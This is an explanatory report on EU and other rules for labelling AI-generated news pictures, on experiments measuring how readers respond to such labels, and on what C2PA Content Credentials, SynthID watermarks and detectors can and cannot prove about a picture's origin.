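The EU offers three free icons: a basic one, one for fully AI-generated content and one for content that AI partly modified. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* describes user tests in which people recognised the basic icon better with text beside it. Labelling is mandatory, but using the icons is optional, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) quotes the Commission's warning that using an icon "does not establish legal compliance by itself", since a publisher could make it too faint to see.

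By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, and 219 of them had signed its section for deployers, according to the European Commission's list (2026). Few are recognisable news publishers, and most of those are Lithuanian (including Delfi, 15min and Lrytas) or Greek (including Dimokratia.gr). Getty Images signed both sections. Axel Springer, Deutsche Welle and Agence France-Presse are not on the list, but this is not evidence that they break the law.

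Some businesses may decline to sign the Code because it goes further than the Act. The law firm Reed Smith's *Always read the label* (2026) advises that signing and then failing to comply is worse than not signing. Newspapers may also see little to gain from signing. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that they can rely on their existing editorial procedures for text, and a newspaper that publishes no realistic generated pictures has no use for the icon.

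### Dates, fines and enforcement

Companies whose image generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, but publishers got no extra time to add visible labels. A picture made in autumn 2026 could therefore need a visible label even if it lawfully lacked a machine-readable mark.

The European Commission says that publishers need not retroactively label deep fakes generated before 2 August. It says that text written before that date but published on or after it does need a label, unless the editorial exemption applies. It does not repeat this condition for pictures, so a newspaper could apparently keep using AI-generated pictures of patients that it made in July without labels. The Commission does encourage publishers to label old deep fakes where this doesn't take disproportionate effort.

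A publisher that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a news site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Negligence and intent can affect the size of the fine, but not whether a picture counts as a deep fake.

National authorities will handle most cases against newsrooms, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that the authorities can order companies to correct or withdraw a non-compliant AI system. Companies must generally do so within 15 working days, which is slow for news.

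Enforcement officially began on 2 August, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that it depends on member states naming the responsible authorities and giving them enough resources. In Luxembourg, for example, a bill proposed the media regulator ALIA for the role. Reed Smith wrote in August that mainly consumer and data protection authorities were scrutinising synthetic content, and that the market surveillance authorities had yet to enforce Article 50.

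### China, India and the United States

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to add visible labels to content that could mislead the public and hidden labels to the files. Platforms must check for the hidden labels, and users who post generated content must declare it. The duty to declare applies to anyone who posts the content, so it could cover republishers who fall outside Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act.

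India also relies heavily on platforms for labelling. Under rules in force since 20 February 2026, large social media companies must ask users whether a post is synthetic, take technical steps to check the answer, and label the post if it is. The rules cover realistic depictions of people and events but exempt routine editing such as colour correction.

California's AI Transparency Act requires the makers of large image generators to offer a free detection tool, put hidden disclosures in their output and let users add a visible one. It does not require newspapers to label the pictures they print. Legislators postponed its start to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. A New York bill introduced in early 2026, the FAIR News Act, would require labels on news content that generative AI substantially created. As introduced, it would also require a human to review that content before publication,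 but unlike in the EU, the review would not remove the need for a label.

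## How readers judge an outlet that uses or labels generated pictures

EU law now requires publishers to label realistic generated pictures, and the labels could lose them readers. Adena and colleagues ran the most direct test of this so far, using the photograph of the Los Angeles protest and its imitation from DALL·E. They found almost no difference in how many readers wanted more from the outlet, but a wide gap between readers who thought the picture was AI-generated and those who didn't. How many readers a publisher would lose by labeling a picture depends on what explains that gap.

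### The protest experiment

The researchers recruited 2,870 British readers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They set quotas for age, gender and politics, but 62 per cent of the sample had a degree, compared with about 34 per cent of the population. While reading, everyone knew they could ask for The Conversation's free weekly newsletter afterwards. The researchers randomly assigned readers to see either Caroline Brehman's photograph or the imitation, with or without a credit or AI label underneath.

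After reading, people answered questions in an order that turned out to matter. They first chose whether they wanted the newsletter. They then answered yes or no to whether the image was AI-generated, with no "unsure" option. Last, they rated The Conversation's accuracy, trustworthiness and overall quality from 1 to 5.

| What the reader saw | Said the picture was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter | Wanted it, among those who said "not AI" | Wanted it, among those who said "AI" |
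|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% | 41% | 31% |
| Photograph, credited | 42.9% | 39.3% | 42% | 36% |
| Generated picture, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% | 42% | 31% |
| Generated picture, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% | 41% | 33% |

(The last two columns follow from the regression results in the paper's appendix.)

Without a line of text, readers could not tell the pictures apart. Nearly half called the real photograph AI-generated, slightly more than said the same of the fake one. Readers had to pick an answer even if they had no idea, and pure guessing would give 50 per cent, so this doesn't show that nearly half were convinced the photograph was fake. Surveys that offer a wider choice of answers find much less suspicion. In the *Generative AI and news report 2025*, from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, only around 10 per cent of people in the European countries covered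 said they often or always suspected that an unlabelled news story was partly or wholly AI-generated.

The label had little effect. Nearly half of the readers who saw the words "AI-generated image" under the picture later said that the image was not AI-generated. A rough calculation suggests that only about 11 per cent took the label in. It assumes that all of those readers said the image was AI-generated, and that the rest guessed as readers of the unlabelled version did. The same calculation for Brehman's credit gives about 9 per cent. Both figures are uncertain (the one for the label could be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent), but they are low for people who spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the page.

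Newsletter requests stayed between 36.5 and 39.3 per cent, and chance could explain all the differences. Adena and colleagues call this a precise null result. It is precise for such experiments, which could have missed effects smaller than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, but a publisher might use a stricter standard. If a generated picture cut requests from 37 to 34 per cent, the outlet would lose one new subscriber in twelve, and this study would probably not have detected the drop.

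Readers rated The Conversation the same whether they saw the unlabelled generated picture or the uncredited photograph. They rated it about 0.15 standard deviations lower with the labelled generated picture than with the credited photograph, a statistically significant difference. Because readers were randomly assigned a version, this is the best available evidence that openly using a generated picture lowers readers' opinion of an outlet. The pictures alone made no difference, so the label and the credit must account for the gap.

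The effect is small, and the experiment may have inflated it. Readers rated the outlet immediately after a question about whether its picture was AI-generated, which suggested the idea to anyone who hadn't thought of it. People reading the news at home don't see that question.

The picture also stood in for a record of a real protest, an evidential use that most newsrooms with a policy on pictures would forbid. Readers might react quite differently to a labelled drawing of a bitcoin or a robot, so this experiment can't show how such an illustration would affect trust in a magazine.

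### Suspicion and low opinion

Readers who thought the picture was AI-generated were about ten points less likely to want the newsletter, and the gap in ratings of The Conversation was even larger. Among readers who saw the uncredited photograph, 23 per cent of those who thought it was AI-generated gave the outlet one of the two lowest marks for trustworthiness, compared with about 5 per cent of those who thought it was a photograph.

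The paper makes the newsletter result look more surprising than it is. The researchers divided readers by whether they had identified the picture correctly. The generated picture lowered demand by about ten points among those who were right and raised it by about as much among those who were wrong. The researchers conclude that AI images help an outlet when readers don't notice them and hurt it when they do.

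But readers of the photograph were right if they said "not AI", and readers of the generated picture were right if they said "AI". Among readers who were right, 41 per cent of those shown the photograph wanted the newsletter, against 31 per cent of those shown the generated picture. Among readers who were wrong, the figures were 31 and 42 per cent. The result reverses because both comparisons set readers who thought their picture was real against readers who thought it was AI-generated.

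In the table, among readers who believed they had seen a photograph, 41 per cent of those who were right wanted the newsletter, as did 42 per cent of those who were wrong. An unnoticed fake did better than a real photograph only when readers wrongly took the photograph for a fake. Adena and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that whether the picture was real made no systematic difference among readers who held the same belief about it.

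Suspecting that the picture was AI-generated may have put readers off the outlet, as the researchers argue, or readers who already distrusted the outlet or the press may have been quicker to suspect the picture. Readers were asked about AI only after the newsletter choice, so someone who found the article slanted could have turned down the newsletter and then guessed "yes".

Survey evidence suggests that people's distrust of the news may come before their beliefs about how newsrooms use AI. The Reuters Institute asked people how often they thought journalists check AI output before publishing it. Among people who strongly trusted the news in their country, 57 per cent said "always" or "often", compared with 19 per cent of those who strongly distrusted it. Few people in either group can have watched a journalist at work, so their general trust in the news probably shaped their answers.

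However, readers' demographics, politics and media habits explain only a little of the gap. Adjusting for them shrank the gap among people who saw the uncredited photograph from 9.8 to 8.2 points. The researchers didn't adjust for what each reader thought of The Conversation beforehand, the characteristic that matters most here.

The researchers also tried a statistical method that avoids the problem in principle. Chance did not decide what readers believed, but it did decide which line of text they saw, and the text shifted some beliefs. The method, known as instrumental variables, uses only that shift. The label raised the share of "AI" answers by 5.8 points under the generated picture, while the credit lowered it by 4.3 points under the photograph, so the two effects differ by about ten points. Over the same comparison, the outlet's rating fell by about 0.145 of a standard deviation. If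 changing the minds of 10 per cent of readers moved the average that far, each changed mind must have moved by about ten times as much:

effect of believing the picture is AI = −0.145 ÷ 0.10 = −1.45 standard deviations

This is a very large effect, about twice the raw gap in ratings between people who believed the picture was AI and people who didn't. It is statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from −2.8 to −0.1, so the result shows the direction of the effect but little about its size. For newsletter requests, the same method gives a fall of 27 points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 99 to a rise of 44, which is too wide for the estimate to be useful.

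Even the result for ratings needs caution, because the text changed too few readers' beliefs for the method to be reliable. The usual measure of an instrument's strength was between 7 and 8.5, and researchers generally want at least 10. The method also assumes that the text affected ratings only by changing what readers believed about the picture. But a credit naming a photographer and an agency might make a site look professional even to someone who never doubted the photograph. A label might have side effects too, since one participant who saw it assumed that "the whole article, not just the photo" was AI-generated.

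A labelled generated picture of a news event probably lowers readers' opinion of the outlet a little. It is much less certain that suspecting a picture is generated reduces demand by ten points, because an unknown part of that drop comes from readers who were never likely to sign up.

### What a label costs

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that suspicion causes the whole ten-point gap. An outlet that has already decided to publish a generated picture can then work out what it would lose by labelling it. The label raises the share of readers who believe the picture is AI from 45.8 to 51.6 per cent. Each of those extra 5.8 readers in a hundred becomes ten points less likely to ask for the newsletter:

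5.8% × 10 percentage points ≈ 0.6 percentage points

A loss of 0.6 points would mean about six fewer newsletter requests for every thousand readers. In the experiment by Adena and colleagues, requests rose by 0.2 points with the label, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers would need about 100,000 readers in each group to detect a 0.6-point loss reliably, and the experiment had roughly 700.

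The label reduced sign-ups only slightly, mainly because it changed few readers' minds about whether the picture was AI-generated. If a more prominent label convinced 95 per cent of readers, the share who believed the picture was AI would rise by about 49 points, and the sign-up rate would fall by about five percentage points, a loss of one in eight of the people who would otherwise have signed up. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are asked to put the letters "AI" on the picture, where readers notice them without effort. A publisher that signs it should expect a larger reaction than the experiment found for a line of text under the picture.

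An outlet that must label its pictures but worries about losing readers therefore has an incentive to choose a label that satisfies the rule but that hardly anyone reads. A regulator who counts labels would consider the outlet compliant, even though most readers would be no better informed.

Crediting real photographs involves no such conflict. Brehman's credit reduced the share of readers who thought her photograph was AI-generated by 4.3 percentage points. On the same assumption, that would bring in about four extra newsletter requests per thousand readers. The measured increase in requests was larger, from 36.5 to 39.3 per cent of readers, though this could be due to chance. The credit costs nothing to print, and photographers have long wanted it.

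### What readers say about generated pictures

Readers object to generated pictures more strongly when asked about them directly. In 2025 the Reuters Institute surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US about particular uses of AI in journalism. It found that 26 per cent were comfortable with journalists using AI to create a realistic image when no real photograph was available, while 55 per cent were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar and 19 per cent with an artificial presenter or author. The figures had barely changed since 2024.

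The institute also asked what people expected from news produced mostly by AI with some human oversight. Those who expected it to be cheaper to make outnumbered those who expected it to be more expensive by 39 percentage points, and those who expected it to be less trustworthy outnumbered those who expected it to be more so by 19 points. People apparently think that publishers will save money and readers will get worse news. Readers may therefore take a label as a sign of cost-cutting, which may explain why it can damage an outlet even when the picture is good.

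The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, adding Australia, Finland and Norway to the six surveyed in 2025. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reports that 38 per cent of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24 per cent a year earlier. Comfort with news made entirely by AI has so far not risen with use, and was 12 per cent, the same as in the six countries in 2025.

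Many readers have little experience of labels. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that in the latest survey an average of 24 per cent had seen one in the past week, on any kind of AI-made content. In 2025, 19 per cent said they saw labels on news daily and another 9 per cent weekly. The mix of countries changed between the surveys and national differences are large, so the two results aren't evidence of a decline. In the UK, where Adena and colleagues ran their experiment, only 6 per cent said in 2025 that they saw AI labels daily, compared with about a third in Japan and Argentina. British readers who overlooked the label in the experiment may not have been used to looking for one.

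Surveys show how many people object, but reveal little about why. For *Reality Re-Imag(in)ed* (2025), Strikovic and Cools held four focus groups at the University of Amsterdam in October 2024, with 25 people of varied ages and education. Participants had noticed few AI-generated pictures in the news and weren't confident they would recognise one. They thought they could check a doubtful article, for instance by following its links, but had no idea how to check a doubtful picture.

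Participants' objections depended on what a picture was for. Most did not mind an AI-made cartoon or graph of economic trends, but they objected to AI-made pictures of politics and war. One gave the example of a picture showing two politicians side by side who had never met, and said that with an ordinary photograph, whatever story someone writes around it, "the images are real". The participants had no training in journalism but arrived on their own at something close to the distinction between illustrative and evidential use. In Australia, RMIT University's report similarly found that most participants accepted AI-made icons for an infographic but disliked the idea of an AI avatar presenting the news. They were also more comfortable with a tool if they had used something similar, such as background blur on a video call.

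The Dutch participants wanted disclosure they couldn't miss. One suggested marking the corner of the picture with a logo that a reader would understand within two seconds. Another wanted the outlet to publish the prompt, to show what the editor had asked for. Yet they struggled to say what they would do with this information, and most trusted the newspapers they already read to use AI responsibly. Strikovic and Cools call this a transparency paradox, though it may be less paradoxical than it sounds. People also want ingredient lists on food they buy without reading the packet, because somebody else might read the list and complain.

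The groups discussed generated pictures in general, and the moderators showed them no examples. Their answers therefore describe how people feel about a picture they already know is AI-generated. In the protest experiment, hardly anyone knew this about the picture they saw. A reader can sincerely object to generated pictures of protests and still ask for the newsletter after looking at one for a minute and a half without recognizing it as generated.

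### Experiments with written articles

Researchers have tested AI notices on text far more often than on pictures. The text results show how people interpret a notice, but they apply only partly to pictures because readers don't treat a paragraph as a recording of anything.

In the best-known early study, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people think it less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. They traced the effect to people's mistaken belief that the label meant AI had done everything, without supervision. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later experiments with similar results. In one, readers trusted labelled articles less even though they judged them accurate and fair, and the effect weakened when the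 outlet listed the article's sources. In another, which paired headlines with images, the label lowered credibility for all topics but made people less willing to share the news only when it was political.

Prajod and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether a fuller notice would help. ChatGPT rewrote articles from outlets such as the BBC and CNN, half of them lightly and half heavily. Each participant read four articles with no notice, followed by eight with notices at the top. Some participants saw single-sentence notices, such as one saying that an AI tool had largely generated the article. Others saw roughly what an ethics committee would recommend, a paragraph that described what the AI had done, confirmed that a human editor had reviewed the result, and gave an address for reporting errors.

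Participants trusted lifestyle articles least, and were least willing to subscribe to the outlet, when the notice was long. On a trust scale with a maximum of 15, lifestyle articles scored 9.9 with no notice, 10.2 with a one-sentence notice and 9.2 with a paragraph-long one. The score for political articles hardly changed. Participants said they would subscribe in 50 per cent of cases without a notice, 44 per cent with a short one and 28 per cent with a long one.

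The study is too small to support firm conclusions. The researchers excluded six of the 40 participants, who had missed or skipped at least one notice despite being told to read them. Only 18 of the remaining 34 saw the long notices, so the 28 per cent represents ten decisions out of 36. The overall fall in subscriptions narrowly missed statistical significance, but the fall for heavily AI-written articles with long notices was significant. Everyone also read the articles without notices first, so some people may have grown bored or more critical by the later articles, regardless of the notices. That wouldn't explain why the short notices did better than the long ones, though, since both groups had the same schedule.

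In interviews afterwards, 22 of the 34 readers said they preferred the detailed notice, and 17 said they would think better of an outlet that disclosed its use of AI. Readers seem to approve of full disclosure as a policy but to think less of the articles that carry it. An editor who chose a label from a reader survey would pick the detailed notice, which did worst in the experiment.

A long notice may draw attention to AI without giving readers anything to do about it. A short one leaves what *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) calls an information gap. Readers learn that AI played some part and then search the text for signs of it. Prajod also warns that outlets could come to use long notices like terms and conditions, to look open while readers scroll past them, though no study has tested this. The paper describes six alternatives that participants suggested,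 all for text. Some would suit pictures better than others.

| Design | What the reader would see | How it would work for a news picture |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted notice | A full notice with the main points marked for quick reading | Useful for a reconstruction, where readers need to know which parts came from a witness |
| Information button | A short notice that opens into a longer one | Well: "AI-generated" stays visible, and the prompt goes behind the button |
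| Outlet-level statement | One page on how the outlet uses AI | Badly, since readers can't tell which pictures it covers |
| Proportion bar | A bar showing, for example, 70% human and 30% AI | Badly, since a narrow strip of invented crowd can change what a photograph records |
| Trust stamp | A seal for responsible use of AI | Only as well as whoever awards it; it leaves the picture's origin unclear |
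| "No AI used" label | A statement that the journalists used no AI | Well for photographs, though a photographer's credit does much of the same work |

Eight of the 11 people who preferred short notices suggested some way to open a longer one, and information buttons were especially popular. An optional longer notice would also let the Dutch participant who wanted to see the prompt do so, without making everyone else read it.

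The design of a notice can mislead readers. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, asked ten designers for ideas, built four of the resulting designs and tested them on 32 readers. Plain text was the least effective at explaining how people and AI had divided the work. But a timeline organised by who did what made AI's part in mostly human articles seem bigger, while a timeline organised by task made mostly AI-written articles seem more human. An outlet could therefore play down its use of AI in mostly AI-written articles by choosing the task timeline, even if the timeline were accurate.

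### Does disclosure punish honest outlets?

Together, these results suggest that an outlet loses a little of its readers' good opinion when it labels a generated picture, but loses nothing when it publishes the same picture without a label, because readers can't tell that it was generated. Labeling therefore penalizes outlets for being honest, even though their conduct gives the least cause for concern.

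The argument leaves out the outlet's other option, which is to use a photograph. In the protest experiment, the credited photograph ranked highest of the four versions in both newsletter requests and ratings. The honest outlet lost its readers' good opinion because it chose to use a generated picture of a news event. The argument is stronger for subjects that nobody can photograph, but the Dutch participants minded generated pictures least for those subjects.

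An outlet that hides a picture's origin also takes a risk. Hiding it pays only if

chance of discovery × loss if discovered < cost of the label

Suppose discovery would lower demand by ten points, which is the gap in the protest experiment and is used here for lack of a better estimate. If a label lowers demand by 0.6 points, an outlet keeps more demand by hiding the picture's origin only when the chance of discovery is below 6 per cent. If nearly everyone notices the label and it lowers demand by five points, hiding the origin keeps more demand whenever that chance is below 50 per cent. The threat of discovery therefore easily justifies a discreet caption, but may not justify a prominent one.

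The real loss could be larger or smaller than ten points. Readers who learn that an outlet hid its use of AI may punish it for the concealment as well as the picture, but many readers will never find out. No participants in these experiments were told that an outlet had hidden its use of AI, so the effect of discovered concealment, the most important number in the calculation, is unknown. The chance of discovery is high for a picture of a disaster or a politician, which strangers will examine, and low for a picture of an invented anxious patient.

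Editors who believe they owe readers the truth will find this sort of calculation irrelevant. If readers think less of an outlet once they know how it made a picture, then the picture's origin matters to them, and an editor who withholds it for that reason is making their decision for them. This argument is convincing about the picture itself but weaker where the label leads readers to believe something false, as it did for the participant who decided that the whole article was AI-generated. An outlet can correct that error without hiding anything by writing "AI-generated image; article by" and the reporter's name. The experiment with long notices suggests that the label should not go into more detail than this.

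If the law requires every newspaper to label its realistic generated pictures, one that does so is at no disadvantage to the others that obey. A competitor that ignores the law still gains until someone enforces it. In the text experiment, 24 of 34 participants wanted governments to regulate AI disclosure in news.

Labelling generated pictures might still increase trust in an outlet in the long run. These experiments all measured reactions within an hour, mostly to a notice that people were seeing for the first time. Over several years, readers might learn that a particular newspaper always labels its generated pictures, and conclude that its unlabelled ones are photographs. In the Reuters Institute survey, 43 per cent expected large differences in how responsibly outlets would use AI, and 28 per cent expected small ones, which suggests that many people are at least prepared to distinguish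 between outlets.

A simple model in the appendix of the protest study helps to show when this would work. A reader doesn't know whether an outlet has high or low standards, and treats a picture that looks AI-generated as a clue. Suppose the reader starts at 50–50, and thinks that 40 per cent of pictures from careful outlets look AI-generated, against 55 per cent from careless ones. (These numbers are invented.) After seeing a picture that looks AI-generated, the reader should put the chance that the outlet is careful at

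0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.55) ≈ 42%

and after seeing one that looks real, at

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.45) ≈ 57%

The outlet loses standing only because the reader expects careless outlets to publish such pictures more often than careful ones do. If careful outlets published them just as often, with labels, both results would be 50 per cent and the penalty would disappear. Labels on cartoons and explanatory drawings could therefore stop harming an outlet's standing if respected newspapers come to use generated ones routinely. Careful outlets mostly refuse to publish realistic generated pictures of news events, so a reader who sees one with a label and thinks less of the newspaper is drawing a reasonable conclusion.

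## What Content Credentials and watermarks can prove

Readers can safely assume that an outlet's unlabelled pictures are photographs only if the outlet knows where they came from, and the British papers that printed the Afghan earthquake pictures did not know. Content Credentials could help. They are signed records, attached to a file, of where a picture came from and what was done to it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body whose members include the BBC and OpenAI, writes the technical rules. Watermarks such as Google's SynthID are signals hidden in the picture itself. An editor can use both to learn something about a picture's origin, but not to confirm that its caption is true.

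### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose an agency photographer takes a picture of a flooded street in Lyon with a camera that supports the C2PA standard. The camera saves the picture with a set of statements, which C2PA calls assertions. According to Nikon's manual, its cameras can record details such as the camera model, the date and time, and the photographer. An assertion can also state whether a camera or an AI system created the picture.

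The camera ties these statements to the picture with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. One standard version, SHA2-256, produces 256 binary digits, so there are about 10^77 possible results. Brightening a single pixel produces a completely different number.

A hash alone would not protect the picture, because anyone who altered it could calculate the new hash and put that in the record. The camera therefore signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. The signature also covers the assertions, so changing either the date in the record or the water level in the picture invalidates the signature.

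A valid signature shows that somebody with the key signed the file, but not who that was. To identify the signer, the reader's software needs a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches that the key belongs to a certain company's product. C2PA keeps a "trust list" to decide which certificates count. C2PA (2025) describes a similar list for time-stamp authorities, which vouch for the time of signing. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, an edition of the full specification, time-stamps allow software to check a signature indefinitely. Even after the camera's certificate expires, the software can confirm that it was valid when the camera signed.

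An editor at the agency crops the photograph and lightens the shadows. The file no longer matches the camera's hash, so the editing program writes a new record that lists the changes, names the original photograph as an "ingredient", and has its own hash and signature. The newspaper's publishing system may add another record when it resizes the picture.

The reader's software can fully check only the newest record, because the file no longer contains the original pixels needed to recalculate the camera's hash. According to C2PA's guide to the standard, the editing program checks the original when importing it and saves the result. The reader therefore relies on the agency's software to confirm that the camera's signature was valid. If the editor used a program that doesn't support the standard, the crop isn't recorded, and the next program's signature covers the picture as that program received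 it.

When the photograph reaches a reader, the software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up the signer. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes three results. "Valid" means nobody has tampered with the file or its record since signing, but the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means the signer is also on the list. The third result is that the software finds no credentials. A website that supports the standard can show a small "Cr" icon on the picture, which opens a panel with the details.

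### A generated picture can be "trusted" too

Suppose a rival newspaper has no photographer in Lyon and an editor asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded street. OpenAI's software records that the picture was created with AI, along with the tool and the time, calculates the hash and signs the record. A sample result in OpenAI's developer documentation lists the issuer as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", the model as "gpt-image", the time of generation to the second, and the state as "trusted".

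That result is correct, because the signer is on the list and nobody has changed the file. But a newspaper reader could easily take "trusted" to mean that the flood happened. "Authentic" can mislead in a similar way. C2PA uses the word for facts that software can confirm are untampered, so it can apply to an intact record of a flood that never happened. Under the EU's AI Act, the same picture would probably count as a deep fake because it falsely appears authentic. A reader who sees the icon but doesn't open the panel can't tell the agency's photograph from the generated picture.

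The record also disappears easily. The deployment guidance warns publishers against screenshotting a generated picture or re-exporting it through tools that remove metadata, because the new file may have no credentials. It also recommends placing a plain-language message near the picture.

### What the signature leaves open

People often run together four questions about a picture, and Content Credentials help with only three of them.

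| Question | What the credentials provide | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed the file? | A signature and a certificate | The signer may be a camera or a program, which leaves the photographer unnamed |
| Has the file changed since? | The hash | Changes made before signing don't show |
| How was the picture made? | The signer's statement | The statement is only as reliable as the signer |
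| Does it truthfully show the event? | No direct evidence | The scene may be staged, or the caption false |

The hash in Content Credentials can be checked mathematically, but the account of how the picture was made is a claim that isn't derived from the pixels. The software can confirm that a camera attached the statement "taken with a camera", but the reader has to trust the maker to have built a camera that attaches it only to photographs.

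Even accurate Content Credentials can't prove that a photograph's caption is true. If Ami Vitale had taken her photographs of women in Guinea-Bissau with a C2PA camera, they would have passed every check when other people used them to illustrate a campaign about Nigeria. The photographs that two girls took of paper fairies in 1917 would also have passed if they had used such a camera. C2PA acknowledges in its guide that provenance alone can't show whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

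Credentials can still help settle factual disputes. If Somali TV Minnesota had signed its recording of Nafisa Fai's speech, the Oregon newsroom could have confirmed which of its two versions came unaltered from the broadcaster. The journalists would still have had to trust the broadcaster, but it had no obvious reason to turn the flag over.

### When a signer turns out to be unreliable

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera with a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Eight days later it confirmed a fault, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera could be made to sign pictures it shouldn't have signed. Nikon suspended the service, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the company said it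 would revoke every certificate it had issued.

Revoking a certificate helps only if the software that checks pictures also checks for revocation. heise online's *Photo news* reports that some checking sites went on accepting the falsified pictures. A reader could therefore have got different results for the same file on different sites. Revocation can also harm honest photographers, because sites that check for it may stop verifying their genuine pictures too.

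Apple designed its system partly in response to weaknesses of this kind. In Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, the sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system can handle them. Apple's servers then turn the signed data into a viewable picture under an Apple signature. Apple (2026) argues that C2PA systems sign too late, and that a failure anywhere in the chain of edits can compromise a picture without the viewer knowing. Apple's system competes with C2PA, but the Nikon case and C2PA's handling of ingredients give Apple's argument some support.

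Apple's time-stamps are especially useful for news. The phone collects a signed time from Apple every 15 minutes on average and requests another after the photograph, so the picture must have been taken between the two. If somebody passed off a Reference Image of last year's flood as today's, the time-stamps would show that it was old, even though the pixels were genuine.

Signing a photo at the sensor guarantees a real exposure, but an editor still has to ask what was in front of the lens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers quickly raised the possibility of photographing a screen. The signature on such a photo is correct because the sensor did record real light.

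### What a watermark shows

Google adds its SynthID watermark after a generator has finished the picture. One program, the encoder, changes the pixels in ways people can't see, and another, the decoder, looks for those changes. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical account, explains that adding the watermark afterwards lets the system work with any generator. Other companies can therefore use it too. OpenAI started using it for its images in May 2026, and Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models*, reports that Apple's models will be covered "soon".

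For some time only Google and selected testers could use the dedicated detector, although anyone could ask Google's Gemini app about a picture. On 7 October 2026 Google opened a public website for checking content from its own tools and those of its partners (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). By then more than 180 billion pieces of content had Google's SynthID watermark (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026), up from 100 billion images and videos in May (InfoQ, 2026).

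An editor checking a doubtful picture may still need several websites. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) surveyed the tools available in summer 2026 and found that Meta used its own watermark, Content Seal, and that TikTok's detector covered only the tools of its parent company, ByteDance.

A positive result is strong evidence that a participating company's software produced the file. In Ali's test, the SynthID check flagged none of 200 photographs, though that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1.5 per cent. But a positive result doesn't show how much of the scene is invented. According to OpenAI's help page, its tool identifies content "generated by, or exported from" OpenAI's products. The photograph of a woman's shoes and bag that Olivia Reingold sharpened with ChatGPT would probably have tested positive, as would a picture of a woman who never existed.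 The tool also can't identify who made a picture or why, or confirm that its caption is right.

A negative result shows much less. The picture may come from a generator that adds no watermark, or may have been made before the generator's company began using one. Ordinary handling can also weaken the signal. The EBU cites a Reuters analysis from July 2026 in which Meta's tool failed to recognise some of Meta's own generated images after cropping, a routine step in picture editing. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

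OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) states that when the company's tool finds neither a watermark nor credentials, it draws no definite conclusion. This is sensible, and editors should do the same. Writing "checked, not AI" beside a picture because one company's tool found nothing would be a serious mistake.

Watermarks hold little information, but they often survive when the attached record is lost. C2PA therefore recommends combining the two. The watermark can point to a copy of the full record stored online, so software can find the record from a screenshot. A fingerprint, a number calculated from the picture's appearance, can do the same without changing any pixels, although the match is only probable. C2PA calls the combination "Durable Content Credentials".

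Detectors look for statistical traces of AI generation, so they can examine a picture without anyone's cooperation, even if its maker wanted to hide its origin.

| | Content Credentials | Watermark | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to cooperate? | Whoever makes, edits and publishes the file | The company behind the generator | Nobody |
| What does a positive result show? | A signer vouches for the stated origin | A participating tool made or processed the picture | The picture resembles generated ones |
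| What if nothing turns up? | Usually very little | Very little about pictures from other generators | It depends on how many fakes the detector misses |
| What is the main weakness? | The record gets lost, or the signer is unreliable | Editing weakens the signal | False alarms on genuine photographs |

The EBU contrasts the watermark tools with a new detector from the chip company Nvidia, which is meant to recognise video from many generators. The EBU got mixed results when it tried the demonstration version. Newsrooms have good reason to use all three methods, but they should give a trusted credential or a positive watermark much more weight than a detector's score.

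### Why a missing record means little

Suppose a news desk receives 10,000 pictures from the public, of which 1,000 are fakes. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the genuine photographs have valid credentials stating that a camera took them, and that 0.1 per cent of the fakes have managed to get such credentials. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Genuine | Fake | Share that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
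| All pictures | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| With camera credentials | 450 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Without them | 8,550 | 999 | 10.5% |

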